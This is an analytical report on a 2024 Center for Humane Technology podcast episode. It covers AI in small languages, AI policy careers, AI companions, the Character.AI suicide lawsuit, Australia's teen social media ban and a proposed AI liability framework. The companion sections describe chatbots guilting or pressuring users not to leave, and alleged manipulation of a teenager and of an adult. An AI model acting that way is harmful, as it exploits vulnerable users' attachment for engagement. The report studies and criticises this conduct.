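# The "Ask Us Anything 2024" episode of Your Undivided Attention: Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin on AI

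## The episode, its speakers and the eight questions

The Center for Humane Technology's *Ask Us Anything 2024* is a 40-minute episode of the podcast *Your Undivided Attention*, released on December 19, 2024. The hosts, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, answer eight questions from listeners, most of them about artificial intelligence. Two colleagues who work on policy, Casey Mock and Camille Carlton, join them partway through.

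The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) is a small American nonprofit, with 17 staff in 2024, that campaigns to change how companies design and make money from social media and AI. Harris, Raskin and Randima Fernando launched it in 2018. Harris had been a design ethicist at Google, where his 2013 presentation urging the company to respect users' attention went viral. CHT's early work was about the attention economy, meaning businesses that earn money by keeping people's attention, usually to sell advertising. This work reached a mass audience through *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary that features all three founders. The podcast began in 2019. Its first question-and-answer episode, *Ask Us Anything*, drew more than 100 responses at the end of 2022, and the format became annual.

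Since 2017, Raskin has also worked on the Earth Species Project, which comes up in the episode and uses AI to decode animal communication. Mock was CHT's chief policy and public affairs officer. He had previously worked for the governors of Vermont and Minnesota and led Amazon's policy on US state and local taxes, according to the Skoll Foundation's short biography, *Casey Mock*. By May 2026 he had left CHT, and the Berlin conference re:publica (2026) listed him as senior policy advisor to the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Carlton, the policy director, studied platform power at the University of California, Berkeley, before she joined CHT, according to Seton Hall Law's *Camille Carlton*.

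### "The AI Dilemma" and the three laws

CHT turned to AI in early 2023. Harris told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that he and Raskin got calls that January from people inside the AI labs. The calls led to a talk, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Harris and Raskin, 2023), which they gave to a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers in San Francisco on March 9, 2023, days before OpenAI launched GPT-4. They also presented the slides to institutions and media organizations in New York and Washington, and a podcast version, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), followed on March 24. In several answers in the 2024 episode, Harris and Raskin assume that the listener knows the talk.

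The talk opens with three rules, which the 2024 episode calls the three laws of technology:

1. When you invent a new technology, you uncover a new class of responsibility.
2. If that technology confers power, it will start a race.
3. If you do not coordinate, the race will end in tragedy.

Raskin gave privacy as an example of a new responsibility. Harris and Raskin told the San Francisco audience that nobody needed a legal right to privacy until mass-produced cameras came onto the market, and that the jurist Louis Brandeis then had to invent one more or less from scratch. Social media illustrated the race, because each company competed for attention and no single company could end the contest by dropping out. The speakers called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, because an algorithm chose what each user saw, and they called generative AI the "second contact". They said humanity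 lost the first and had not repaired the damage when the second began.

These laws are a rule of thumb, and the talk argues for them by example. Harris also told the audience that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. The figure apparently comes from a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Raskin cited that month in an NBC interview written up in *Transcript* (WilliamKiely, 2023). It describes nearly half of the researchers who answered the survey, not half of all AI researchers.

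By December 2024, the AI race seemed to CHT's listeners to be speeding up. In September, OpenAI had announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models. Safety researchers had left the big labs, some with public warnings. In the show notes, Harris and Raskin (2024) refer listeners to an earlier interview with one of them, the former OpenAI engineer William Saunders. One of the questions describes o1 as not far from public access, but OpenAI released the full version on December 5, so the question was probably sent in some time before the episode. Mock's part is more recent. He was speaking from Australia in early December, a week after its parliament banned social media for under-16s.

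### Who asked what, and who answered

The eight questions came in this order:

1. Mark asked how the research on communicating with animals was going, and Raskin described the Earth Species Project's work.
2. Tamuna Chkareuli, a journalist in Georgia, asked which AI threats matter in a country whose language the models do not speak, and Raskin gave most of the answer.
3. Spencer Goodfellow asked what young AI engineers who fear the race should do with their careers, and Raskin and Harris both suggested making the risks concrete through demonstrations.
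4. A recent graduate asked how to enter AI policy before it is too late to matter, a question that Harris passed to Mock.
5. Mira asked about ways out of the attention economy, and all four speakers replied.
6. The co-founder of a "do no harm" framework for design asked why programmers resist shared standards, which Raskin put down to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain.
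7. Krista Ewing asked whether anyone is pressing listed companies in high-risk fields to publish their AI safety budgets, and both hosts wanted more transparency than that.
8. Jason asked for reasons to feel hopeful about 2025, and Harris, who would rather talk about courage, did nearly all the talking.

Raskin and Carlton, rather than Harris, the better-known host, made the episode's strongest remarks on AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants. Raskin warned of a "race to intimacy", and Carlton brought up Sewell Setzer, a teenager who died by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot. Both were answering a question from Mira that was not about companions.

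CHT edited the transcript for clarity but left some errors. The most important is in the career answer, where a speaker labeled as Harris recalls having worked in budget policy and then in tax policy. The speaker is almost certainly Mock, who was Minnesota's director of budget policy and Amazon's lead on state taxes. Nothing in Harris's career fits, and the remark begins by continuing the previous one, which is Mock's. In the last answer, "Ivan's Rocket" must be Elon's, because the show notes link to a video of SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, catching a returning rocket between two metal arms. When Harris compares AI safety with nuclear safety, the "permission access control links" are probably permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons.

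### AI in Georgian

Chkareuli's premise was that hardly anyone in her country worried about generative AI because it did not work in Georgian. Engineers call Georgian a low-resource language, one with little digital text for training AI. She asked what journalists in such places could usefully warn about.

Raskin began with a dilemma. If AI models Georgian badly but makes decisions about Georgians anyway, he said, the result is a Kafkaesque dystopia. If it gets very good at Georgian, the dystopia is Orwellian, by which he presumably meant surveillance, since software that understands a language well can process everything people write in it. So he would not simply tell Georgians to collect data to improve the models.

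He also worried that the Georgian web would fill with "AI slop", poor English content that gets worse in translation, and that AI companies, short of Georgian writing, would train on English and convert the result into Georgian. The resulting Georgian would carry the worldview of English speakers, mostly Americans, and dilute Georgian culture without anyone noticing. Harris added that most Georgian culture online might end up as translated English, with none of the history or subtext that arises only in Georgia.

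Chkareuli's premise about how well models understand Georgian has become outdated the fastest. *GEOLOGICQA* (Koberidze, Elizbarashvili and Tsintsadze, 2025) tested four models on 100 reasoning questions in Georgian, adapted from a school mathematics competition and checked for wording by native speakers. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83% right, DeepSeek-V3 74%, Grok-3 67% and GPT-4o 64%, against an average of 47% for students in the competition. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o seven months before the episode, so the models of late 2024 probably understood more Georgian than Chkareuli assumed. However, these competition puzzles exist in many languages, and the models may have been trained on versions of them. A correct answer is also weak evidence that a model can write a decent Georgian sentence.

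AI is no longer a marginal topic in Georgia. BTU (2026), a report from the Business and Technology University in Tbilisi, puts the share of the country's population using generative AI at 18.2% in the second half of 2025. ChatGPT had about 75% of Georgia's chatbot traffic in April 2026. In a 2025 survey of social media users, the most common use of AI tools was looking up information. So if these products do carry a worldview, most of it reaches Georgia through one American company, OpenAI.

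Bad modeling is still a problem in other languages. Investor.ge's *From manuscripts to machine learning* (2026) reports that people who use AI in Kazakh often get less complete and less accurate answers than people who use it in Russian. Whether that amounts to Raskin's Kafkaesque case depends on who relies on the answers. He had in mind a clumsy system that screens benefit claims, which is more serious than a clumsy chatbot, but he gave no example of such a system.

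He was right about slop, and the problem is older than chatbots. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) examined 6.38 billion web sentences that exist in more than one language and counted how many languages each one appears in. A sentence that appears in eight or more is unlikely to have been translated into all of them by people. Sentences in the ten languages with the most data appeared in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least. The widely translated sentences were also shorter and simpler. English ones averaged 104 characters when they existed in two languages and 60 when they existed in eight or more. The study covers only text that has a translation, so it gives no figure for the web as a whole. But it suggests that machine translation makes up more of what is online in small languages than in big ones, and that the translated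 text tends to have little substance.

Greenlandic Wikipedia is an extreme case. In *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a decision of September 12, 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee agreed to shut that edition down. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two of them had contributed in two decades. Machine translators, and later AI tools, had produced articles that were often nonsense, and the one active administrator had to keep deleting them. The committee thought the site might harm the language. The shortage of editors was as much a problem as the bad text. A few dozen committed editors could have removed the bad articles, and Georgian, with millions of speakers, is much better placed to find such editors.

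Raskin did not mention that machine-made text can also hide its own effects. Developers often test translation systems on sentences from Wikipedia. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) simulated AI contamination of one such test set by replacing the non-English versions of its sentences with translations by GPT-4o-mini. Most translation systems then scored higher, and their ranking could flip. If AI text gets into a small language's reference material, test scores may therefore rise without any improvement that speakers would recognize.

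The worldview claim is harder to judge, because Raskin offered no evidence for it and none of these studies measures whether AI-written Georgian carries American assumptions. Koberidze and colleagues cite research that supports the claim indirectly, showing that text by native writers has a richer vocabulary and more cultural content, and that translated tests often lose meaning specific to a culture. The best case against Raskin comes from Donald Rayfield, the scholar behind a major Georgian-English dictionary. He told Investor.ge that Georgian has been through half a dozen floods of foreign words and kept only a minority of them. That is reassuring about vocabulary but less so about Raskin's worry. In those earlier floods Georgians did the writing and could drop what did not suit them, whereas a model that produces fluent Georgian from mostly English material leaves them no foreign words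 to reject.

Some developers think local ownership offers a way to avoid both dystopias. Baker (2026), in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say*, reports on people building tools for Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, who argue that the technology has to stay under the community's control to guard against malicious use. Georgia has a local effort too, Tbilisi AI Lab's *Kona2-12B-Base* (2025), an open model for Georgian and English. But the lab built it on a base model from the French company Mistral, which is close to the shortcut Raskin predicted, except that Georgians took it themselves. Kona2's license also lets anyone use it, including a police ministry. Local ownership may help with slop and cultural dilution, but it helps much less with surveillance, where the threat can come from a speaker's own government.

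### Getting into AI policy

The graduate who asked the fourth question was struggling to find work and feared that by the time they found a job, AI would have moved too far for a newcomer to make a difference. Mock recommended learning how government and the law work, how to talk to policymakers, and how politics and the media shape what happens, rather than committing to a subject at the start. He said the field moves so fast that the most attractive policy six months ago may not be the one that lasts.

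He then added, in apparent contradiction, that government needs people who understand the technology, so the graduate should look for "the spaces between" and learn both policy and, at a deep level, AI. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the general skills come first. He was almost certainly also the speaker who said that influence in government is often found in unglamorous places, and that he had gone into budget and tax policy because that is where the money flows. A newcomer need not wait for a federal AI job. Raskin finished by suggesting a longer-term use of AI, simulating a policy to find its side effects before anyone enacts it. He conceded that no one in power was using such tools yet, and guessed that it would take three to five years.

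The obvious objection to the apprenticeship Mock recommended is that it is slow, and the graduate was worried about time. Someone who expects the decisive choices within two or three years would do better to specialize at once and go wherever those choices are being made. Mock did not really answer this objection, beyond admitting that everyone in the field struggles with the pace.

His advice about where to look has held up well, however. State legislatures passed 345 technology policy laws across 48 states in 2025, according to *Scott Babwah Brennen*, CSMaP's page on the New York University researcher. The same page lists an analysis of public utility commissions, the state bodies that oversee electricity supply, as emerging players in AI regulation.

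## AI companions and the competition for intimacy

Congress has done little, so state legislatures have also written much of the American law on AI companions. Those laws are narrower than what Raskin asked for in the episode. He wanted strict limits or a ban on using AI to commoditize human intimacy, with no exception for adults.

### From attention to intimacy

Mira had asked about ways out of the attention economy, and Raskin answered by describing what might come after it. He began with the social media feed, the "first contact" of the 2023 talk. According to the Center for Humane Technology's transcript, he said that feeds changed people just by rearranging what others had posted. Generative AI also writes the posts. He called this stage "2.5 contact", presumably because it combines the two earlier ones, with software both writing posts and learning which ones hold people's attention.

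Raskin said that optimizing people for attention changes who they are as well as how they behave. Politicians become Twitter personalities instead of people who pass laws, and journalists turn to clickbait. He expected the same thing to happen in many more areas of life. CHT has long described social media companies as competing in a "race to the bottom of the brain stem", in which they trigger ever more basic impulses. Raskin thought this would become a "race to intimacy", against which people have no protection. He imagined going back to 2012 and strictly limiting or banning the use of AI to commoditize attention. He said the world would be very different today, and that people would be just as grateful for a rule on intimacy now.

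Harris had made a related point about animals in the episode's first answer. Researchers can play a whale's call back to it without knowing what the call means, and Harris compared social media to an AI that does this to people with "human outrage sounds". It finds a post that angers one group and tries it on another, without knowing what the anger is about. The comparison explains how software can change a culture without anyone intending it, but it fits a feed better than a companion, because a ranking algorithm can work from clicks alone, while a chatbot has to process what someone writes in order to reply. A companion can still share the feed's crude target. A company can train a chatbot to keep people talking, and the length of a conversation doesn't measure whether they benefit.

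Some evidence suggests that companion apps work this way. In 2025, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps and found that the bots' replies often made users feel guilty for leaving, teased them with a reason to stay or pressured them in some other way. In experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and people stayed more out of curiosity or annoyance than enjoyment.

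Raskin's claim about identity is weaker. Social media may have rewarded politicians who already craved attention, rather than turning restrained ones into performers. Politics would look much the same either way, but only the second explanation involves a change in anyone's values, which is the idea he applied to intimacy. His proposal is also vague. Dating apps and paid therapy chatbots both use AI to make money from intimacy, and he did not say whether he would ban them. A narrower rule might forbid companies to train chatbots to deepen users' attachment for profit, while still allowing adults to have AI companions.

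### The Setzer case

Carlton followed Raskin with an example. In April 2023, Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, started using Character.AI, an app that lets people chat with AI characters, many of them created by other users. He died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google on October 22, 2024.

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) was involved in the case from early on. Its *Litigation Case Study* describes CHT as an expert consultant to Garcia's lawyers. CHT staff taught the lawyers how the technology works, researched the app's design and helped shape the argument that a race toward human-level AI had driven that design. Carlton's account is therefore not independent confirmation of the lawsuit's claims.

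*Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), by Garcia's lawyers at Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project, alleged that the company had made its characters seem human, marketed them to children and failed to warn parents of dangers it knew about. By the family's account, Setzer became withdrawn, quit his basketball team and wrote that he could not go a day without one of the characters. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media.

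Carlton told listeners that Setzer died "after months of manipulation and prompting" by a companion bot. That was the family's allegation, and no court ever ruled on whether it was true. The case got as far as the defendants' motions to dismiss, which Judge Anne Conway decided in US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), issued that May. At that stage a judge must assume the allegations are true and decide only whether they would support a legal claim. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the rest proceed, including negligence and product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm from unsafe products.

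Two of her rulings could matter in later cases. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks or the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas the characters expressed. She also said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. She left that question open but accepted that the company could invoke its users' free-speech rights.

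Conway kept the founders as defendants, but gave Garcia time to gather evidence on whether the court had jurisdiction over them and let the founders raise their objection again after 90 days. CHT's case study overstates this part of the order. Because the founders remained defendants, CHT claims the ruling pierced the corporate veil, which means holding a company's owners personally responsible.

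The defendants settled in January 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports an agreement in principle with no disclosed terms and no admission of liability. Four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, also settled, according to CNN's Duffy. There was no trial, so no jury considered whether the app contributed to Setzer's death.

A jury would have found that difficult. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discuss suicide with it in a given week, a figure that JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* repeats. Among so many people, some would die by suicide whatever a chatbot did, so a family has to prove what the product changed for one person. In Setzer's case, the jury would have had to decide whether the app caused the symptoms his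 therapist saw, worsened them, or was something he turned to because of them.

### Training data, subscriptions and the Google deal

Carlton said Character.AI had tried to maximize attention as social media companies do, but to get data for training its language model rather than to sell ads. She said the company wanted to stay in the race to build the most powerful model. The complaint likewise alleges that the defendants marketed the app to children to get data that was otherwise very hard to obtain.

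While Setzer was using the app, Character.AI trained its own models and described a "closed-loop strategy" of feeding people's chats back into training. Its $9.99 monthly subscriptions covered only a small part of its costs. Garcia's lawyers estimated that it had about 139,000 subscribers, which works out at roughly $1.4 million a month, against monthly operating costs of $30 million. They calculated that the company would have had to charge each subscriber about $215 a month to break even.

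However, a loss does not prove that the company was after data, since startups often lose money for years while they build an audience. Noam Shazeer, a founder, said in May 2023 that the company was starting with subscriptions and would make more money from consumers as the product improved. Setzer paid for the premium version. The lawyers also alleged another motive, that the founders knew the company would not be profitable but that building large models made them more valuable to a big buyer.

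In August 2024, Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's models and hire both founders and several other employees. This gives Carlton's account some support, because Google was paying partly for models trained on people's chats. But it was also paying for Shazeer, who had helped develop the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, so we can't tell from the price how much the chats were worth. After the deal, Character.AI stopped building its own models and began adapting free ones such as Meta's Llama. The company had therefore left the race Carlton described by the time she spoke, but it was still in that race when Setzer was using the app.

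Evidence gathered for a trial might have resolved the matter, but the parties settled first. Conway had let the family argue that the defendants unfairly profited from Setzer's data, but noted that their claim that Google had access to it might turn out to be untrue.

In Center for Humane Technology's *Ask Us Anything 2025* (2025), a listener asked why companies give expensive AI to children who have no money. Raskin said the main aim was market dominance, which depends on winning users young. Harris also cited the lifetime value of a user, intimate chat logs that rivals lack, and in-app purchases charged to a parent's credit card. This broader explanation is more convincing than the data motive alone because it also covers why a company with no model to train would want a child's loyalty.

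Attachment has not been a reliable way to make money, at least for Character.AI. Investors valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2023, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. It filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026, and agreed to sell some of its assets to Disney, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026). By then it had lost its founders, faced several lawsuits and shut minors out of its main feature, so its failure is weak evidence about companions in general. People also turn to general-purpose chatbots for company, and those have other sources of income.

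### What the studies found

*When lonely hearts turn to AI* (Laine Perfas, 2026) cites research showing that more than a quarter of American adults, including nearly 40% of those under 50, use chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes. The nonprofit Common Sense Media found that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion by mid-2025. If companions relieve loneliness, a ban would deprive many people of that relief.

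Experiments suggest that AI companions reduce loneliness, at least for a while. In the best-known work, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* by De Freitas and colleagues, people felt less lonely after talking to a companion than after watching YouTube, and the improvement was about the same as after talking to a human stranger. The relief also appeared over a week of use. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which summarizes these experiments, attributes the relief to feeling heard.

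A stranger is a low standard of comparison, though. The same review describes a study in which people texted either a companion chatbot or a randomly chosen human peer every day, and texting the peer reduced loneliness more. The comparison somewhat favored the humans, because the human pairs had met briefly in person and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

Longer trials have been less encouraging. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day either chatting with a companion or playing word games. After 21 days, they found no significant effect on social health or relationships. That is reassuring about light use, but the trial did not test the kind of dependence that Garcia described.

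The largest trial came from MIT and OpenAI in 2025. Cathy Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Voice seemed to help with loneliness more than text at first, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Across all groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

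That last result, which critics of companions tend to cite, is weaker than it sounds. The researchers randomized the kind of conversation but not the amount, so lonely people may simply have chatted more. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it also cannot show whether people would have been better off without one. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship to lower well-being through less contact with people, but someone who is already withdrawing from friends may turn to an app as a result.

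These studies suggest that companions provide real short-term relief but pose a plausible risk to heavy users, especially those with little human support. They make a stronger case for targeting designs that push people toward heavy use than for banning companions. None lasted long enough to test Raskin's larger claim that years of optimization would change who people are.

### Objections to a ban for everyone

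Opponents of a general ban would first argue that adults don't need a legislature's permission to use a chatbot for company. Someone who is housebound or recently bereaved may reasonably prefer an hour with a chatbot to an hour alone. Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, told Laine Perfas that chatbots always take the user's side and so remove the friction through which people grow morally and socially. She may be right, but governments let adults make many other choices that don't help them grow.

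Taking a companion away can also do harm. When Character.AI restricted minors' use, even lawyers for the families suing it worried about the effect on young people who had become dependent. Adults may soon lose their companions too, as the company warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind down the platform if it found no suitable buyer.

Protecting only minors avoids some of this, but it requires companies to find out which users are children. To do that, they must check adults' ages too and collect more personal information. Raskin's proposal would not need age checks, because it makes no distinction by age.

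There is also a free-speech objection. The free-speech group FIRE argues in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the First Amendment has blocked similar lawsuits against other media for decades, and that Conway gave the issue only a cursory look. FIRE urged her to allow an immediate appeal, as did the digital rights groups CDT and EFF in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). The case settled before an appeals court ruled on the question. A law that controls what a chatbot may express is probably more vulnerable to this objection than one that controls how a company trains it or charges for it.

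### Rules for minors

*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes two state laws from the autumn of 2026. The table compares these laws with Raskin's proposal and Character.AI's policy.

| Measure | Whom it covers | What it does | Who enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raskin's proposal, December 2024 | Everyone | Strictly limits or bans using AI to commoditize intimacy | Not specified |
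| Character.AI's policy, announced October 2025 | Its users under 18 | Ends open-ended chats and adds age checks | The company |
| California's law, signed September 2026 | Children who use chatbots | Makes developers assess risks to children and show how they tried to remove them | Independent auditors check compliance |
| New York's law, signed October 28, 2026 | Chatbot users under 18 | Bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" | The attorney general can sue for damages, a shutdown or the destruction of data |

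New York's law comes closest to what Raskin had in mind, because several of the banned features are ways of creating intimacy. From January 1, 2027, a chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is a real person, has emotions or has a relationship with them, and it may not flatter the child or encourage secrecy. AFP's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026) adds that companies such as OpenAI will have to verify ages, so the law reaches well beyond apps sold as companions.

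Critics object to this breadth. Tech:NYC, an industry group, says the vague wording could cut teenagers off from tutoring, homework help and coding assistants. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, which does not represent the industry, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behavior begins. Praising a correct answer is part of a tutor's job, for example, so regulators will have to decide how much praise counts as flattery.

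California leaves the design to developers and asks them to prove that they have dealt with the risks. This is more flexible and could catch a harmful feature that New York's legislators did not think of, but it depends on auditors knowing what to look for. Character.AI's policy went furthest for the children it covered because it removed open-ended chat, but it was voluntary and came a year after Garcia sued. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* reports that Garcia and other critics doubted the policy would be enough.

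None of the three protects adults, who are the subject of some of the newer complaints. The family of a 23-year-old graduate student in Texas is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to ignore them before he died by suicide. In October 2026 eight states sued the company under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults, according to Levy. If the states win on the claim about adults, existing laws could give adults some protection without the ban that Raskin wanted.

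## Regulation: liability, limits on engagement, and disclosure

Raskin's proposal on intimacy came at the end of a longer exchange about regulation. Mira had divided solutions into interim ones that reduce immediate risk, such as banning phones in schools or setting age limits on platforms, and long-term ones that disrupt the attention economy by helping companies find other ways to make money. For the long term, she suggested fines that make the attention economy less profitable, like those the European Commission can impose under its Digital Services Act. She also wanted competition policy that gives newcomers a chance and some way of encouraging sustainable business models.

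Harris replied with the three-level scale that the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) uses. Triage reduces harm immediately, transition changes companies' incentives, and transformation upgrades the institutions that govern technology. In CHT's transcript, he gave liability and new business models as examples of transition, and Carlton described her list as "middle point interventions". The speakers did not sort every measure, so some placements below are inferences from the reasons they gave.

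| Measure | Who raised it | Stage | What it is meant to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School phone bans and Australia's under-16 ban | Mira, Mock | Triage | Limit harm now |
| Fines | Mira | Transition | Make the attention economy less profitable |
| Competition policy and antitrust | Mira, Carlton | Transition | Make room for companies with other business models |
| Liability | Harris, Carlton | Transition | Make companies pay for harm |
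| Stronger data privacy | Carlton | Transition | Protect people's freedom to think |
| Delay and other friction | Raskin | Transition | Cut the engagement that companies profit from |

Nothing in the table counts as transformation, although Carlton said the middle measures were supposed to lead to it. Raskin's suggestion that governments simulate policies before enacting them is the closest example in the episode.

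### Buying time in Australia

Mock called Australia's ban somewhat simplistic, but he thought it could give governments time to find durable ways to change companies' incentives. The law, which took effect in December 2025, requires major platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts.

The early results are modest. The country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, found that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% in December to 42.1% in March 2026, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The share who used a platform, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. If everyone with an account also used it, the share using platforms without one rose from about 34% to 39%, so many of the children who lost accounts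 probably kept watching. Losing an account may still help a little, because the platform then has less data about the viewer to use in picking the next video.

Researchers at the University of Newcastle surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before Australia's social media ban for under-16s and again three months after it began. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms. About two-thirds of participants had encountered an age check, usually one that relied on a photo or on the age they typed in. Between 15% and 19% used a fake account, and between 9% and 29% used someone else's. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and stayed the same among 12- and 13-year-olds.

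The regulator blames weak age checks and is investigating five platforms. The government plans to double the maximum fine to 99 million Australian dollars and has compared the ban to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. The comparison is fair in that few people think the drinking age is useless just because plenty of teenagers drink. It is weaker on age checks, because a shop that sells alcohol usually can't take a customer's word for their age.

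Three months is also too short to judge Mock's argument. The figures mostly describe children who were already on social media, and the ban may do more for those who would otherwise have joined at 11 or 12. Gilbert (2026), in *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health*, reports research suggesting that when children start may matter as much as restricting access. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports no statistically significant change in children's chatbot use, so there is no clear sign that they are swapping social media for chatbots.

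### Slowing engagement down

Raskin thought Mira's list lacked a measure aimed at engagement itself. He said a tax or fee at the end adds a little friction but does not change the business model, whereas a limit on engagement "starts to hit the companies where it really hurts". His example was latency, a delay between what a user does and what happens next.

He did not work out the details, but a law could, for example, require a three-second pause before each new video. Someone who watched five videos would wait 15 seconds, and someone who watched 400 would wait 20 minutes. The burden would fall mainly on heavy users, and regulators would not have to decide which videos were harmful.

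The case against taxes and fines is weaker than Raskin suggested. A flat annual fee would indeed leave a company's incentives unchanged, because the company would owe the same amount however long people stayed, but a tax on each hour of use would make every extra hour less profitable. A fine for breaking a design rule can also work if it costs the company more than it gains by breaking the rule. Delay deliberately wastes people's time, including that of someone checking on a sick relative. It would also have to apply to every platform at once, or users would leave for the fastest.

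### CHT's liability framework

The Center for Humane Technology's main policy proposal of 2024, *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*, was about liability. It would treat the riskiest AI systems as products and their developers as manufacturers. Mock discussed it that September in the center's podcast episode *AI Is Moving Fast. We Need Laws that Will Too*.

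The framework applies to systems that CHT calls "inherently dangerous". Some qualify because of what the model can do. These are the "dual-use foundation models" of President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which are powerful general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. Others qualify because of how people use them, whatever the model's size. These uses include decisions about someone's job, housing, credit, education, health care, insurance or treatment by the justice system. They also include critical infrastructure, vehicles, medical devices, attempts to influence voters, sorting people by traits such as race or religion, and collecting biometric data without consent.

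AI companions are not on the list. The framework would have covered a companion app only if it ran on one of the most powerful models, even though CHT was helping with the Setzer lawsuit by the following month. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so a bill based on the framework would need a new definition of those models.

Developers would owe their customers reasonable care in designing a product and warning about its dangers, including those from foreseeable misuse. To win a lawsuit, a person would have to prove that the product probably caused the harm and was unreasonably unsafe in its design or its warnings.

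The design test compares the risk at the time of release with the cost of avoiding it. In symbols, which CHT does not use, a design is unsafe if

P × L > B + U

where P is the likelihood of the harm, L is its seriousness, B is the burden of making a safer design and U is the usefulness that the safer design would sacrifice. Judge Learned Hand proposed a similar formula for negligence in 1947.

Under the warning test, a developer is liable if it could have given a better warning and the danger was likely and serious enough that it should have. Courts would consider what testing before release could have revealed and whether users would have known about the danger anyway. If a developer should have learned of a danger after release, it would have to make reasonable efforts to send out updates, recall the product or notify the people affected.

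The framework also includes duties that apply before any harm occurs. Developers would have to test their systems at least as strictly as the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends, reduce the risks they find and publish an AI Data Sheet, which CHT modeled on the safety sheets for hazardous chemicals. The sheet would list the system's intended uses, the sources and volume of its training data, the foreseeable risks, what the developer did about them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The Department of Commerce could ask a federal court to enforce these duties.

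In return, courts would presume that companies meeting the requirements had acted reasonably, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. People and businesses could sue developers. The Attorney General could also sue deployers (businesses that use someone else's AI system), although small businesses would be exempt.

Suppose clinics buy an app that decides how soon patients see a doctor. A woman types in her symptoms, the app rates her chest pain as routine, and she has a heart attack before her appointment. The framework covers the app because the app affects access to health care. Before release, the developer's tests suggested that the app would make this mistake with 40 patients a year, at an average cost of $500,000 each, or $20 million a year in total. Sending every chest-pain case to a nurse would have cost $2 million a year, and the slower service would have cost another $1 million. The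 design was unsafe because the expected harm of $20 million was far more than the $3 million cost of preventing it.

If the nurses had cost $30 million, the design claim would fail. The woman could still argue that the app should have told people with chest pain to call an ambulance, which would have cost almost nothing. If the developer had published its test results and met the other requirements, the court would begin by presuming that it took reasonable care. The developer would lose that protection if it had left the results out of the Data Sheet. If the clinic had ignored a clear warning from the developer, the woman would have to rely on ordinary malpractice law, because only the Attorney General could use the framework against the clinic.

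It isn't clear how much the presumption would add. Even without the presumption, the woman has to prove that the app was unsafe, so it matters only if courts demand stronger evidence than usual. CHT does not say how much stronger the evidence would have to be.

### Objections to liability

One objection is that the framework is unnecessary. The Center for Humane Technology's *Policy in Action* claims that consumers have no meaningful legal recourse if an AI product harms them, but the policy writer Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* that AI companies already face liability under existing law. Later cases favor Ball. In 2025, Judge Conway allowed product liability claims over Character.AI's design to proceed, and in 2026, plaintiffs won verdicts against Meta and Google over social media's harm to young people.

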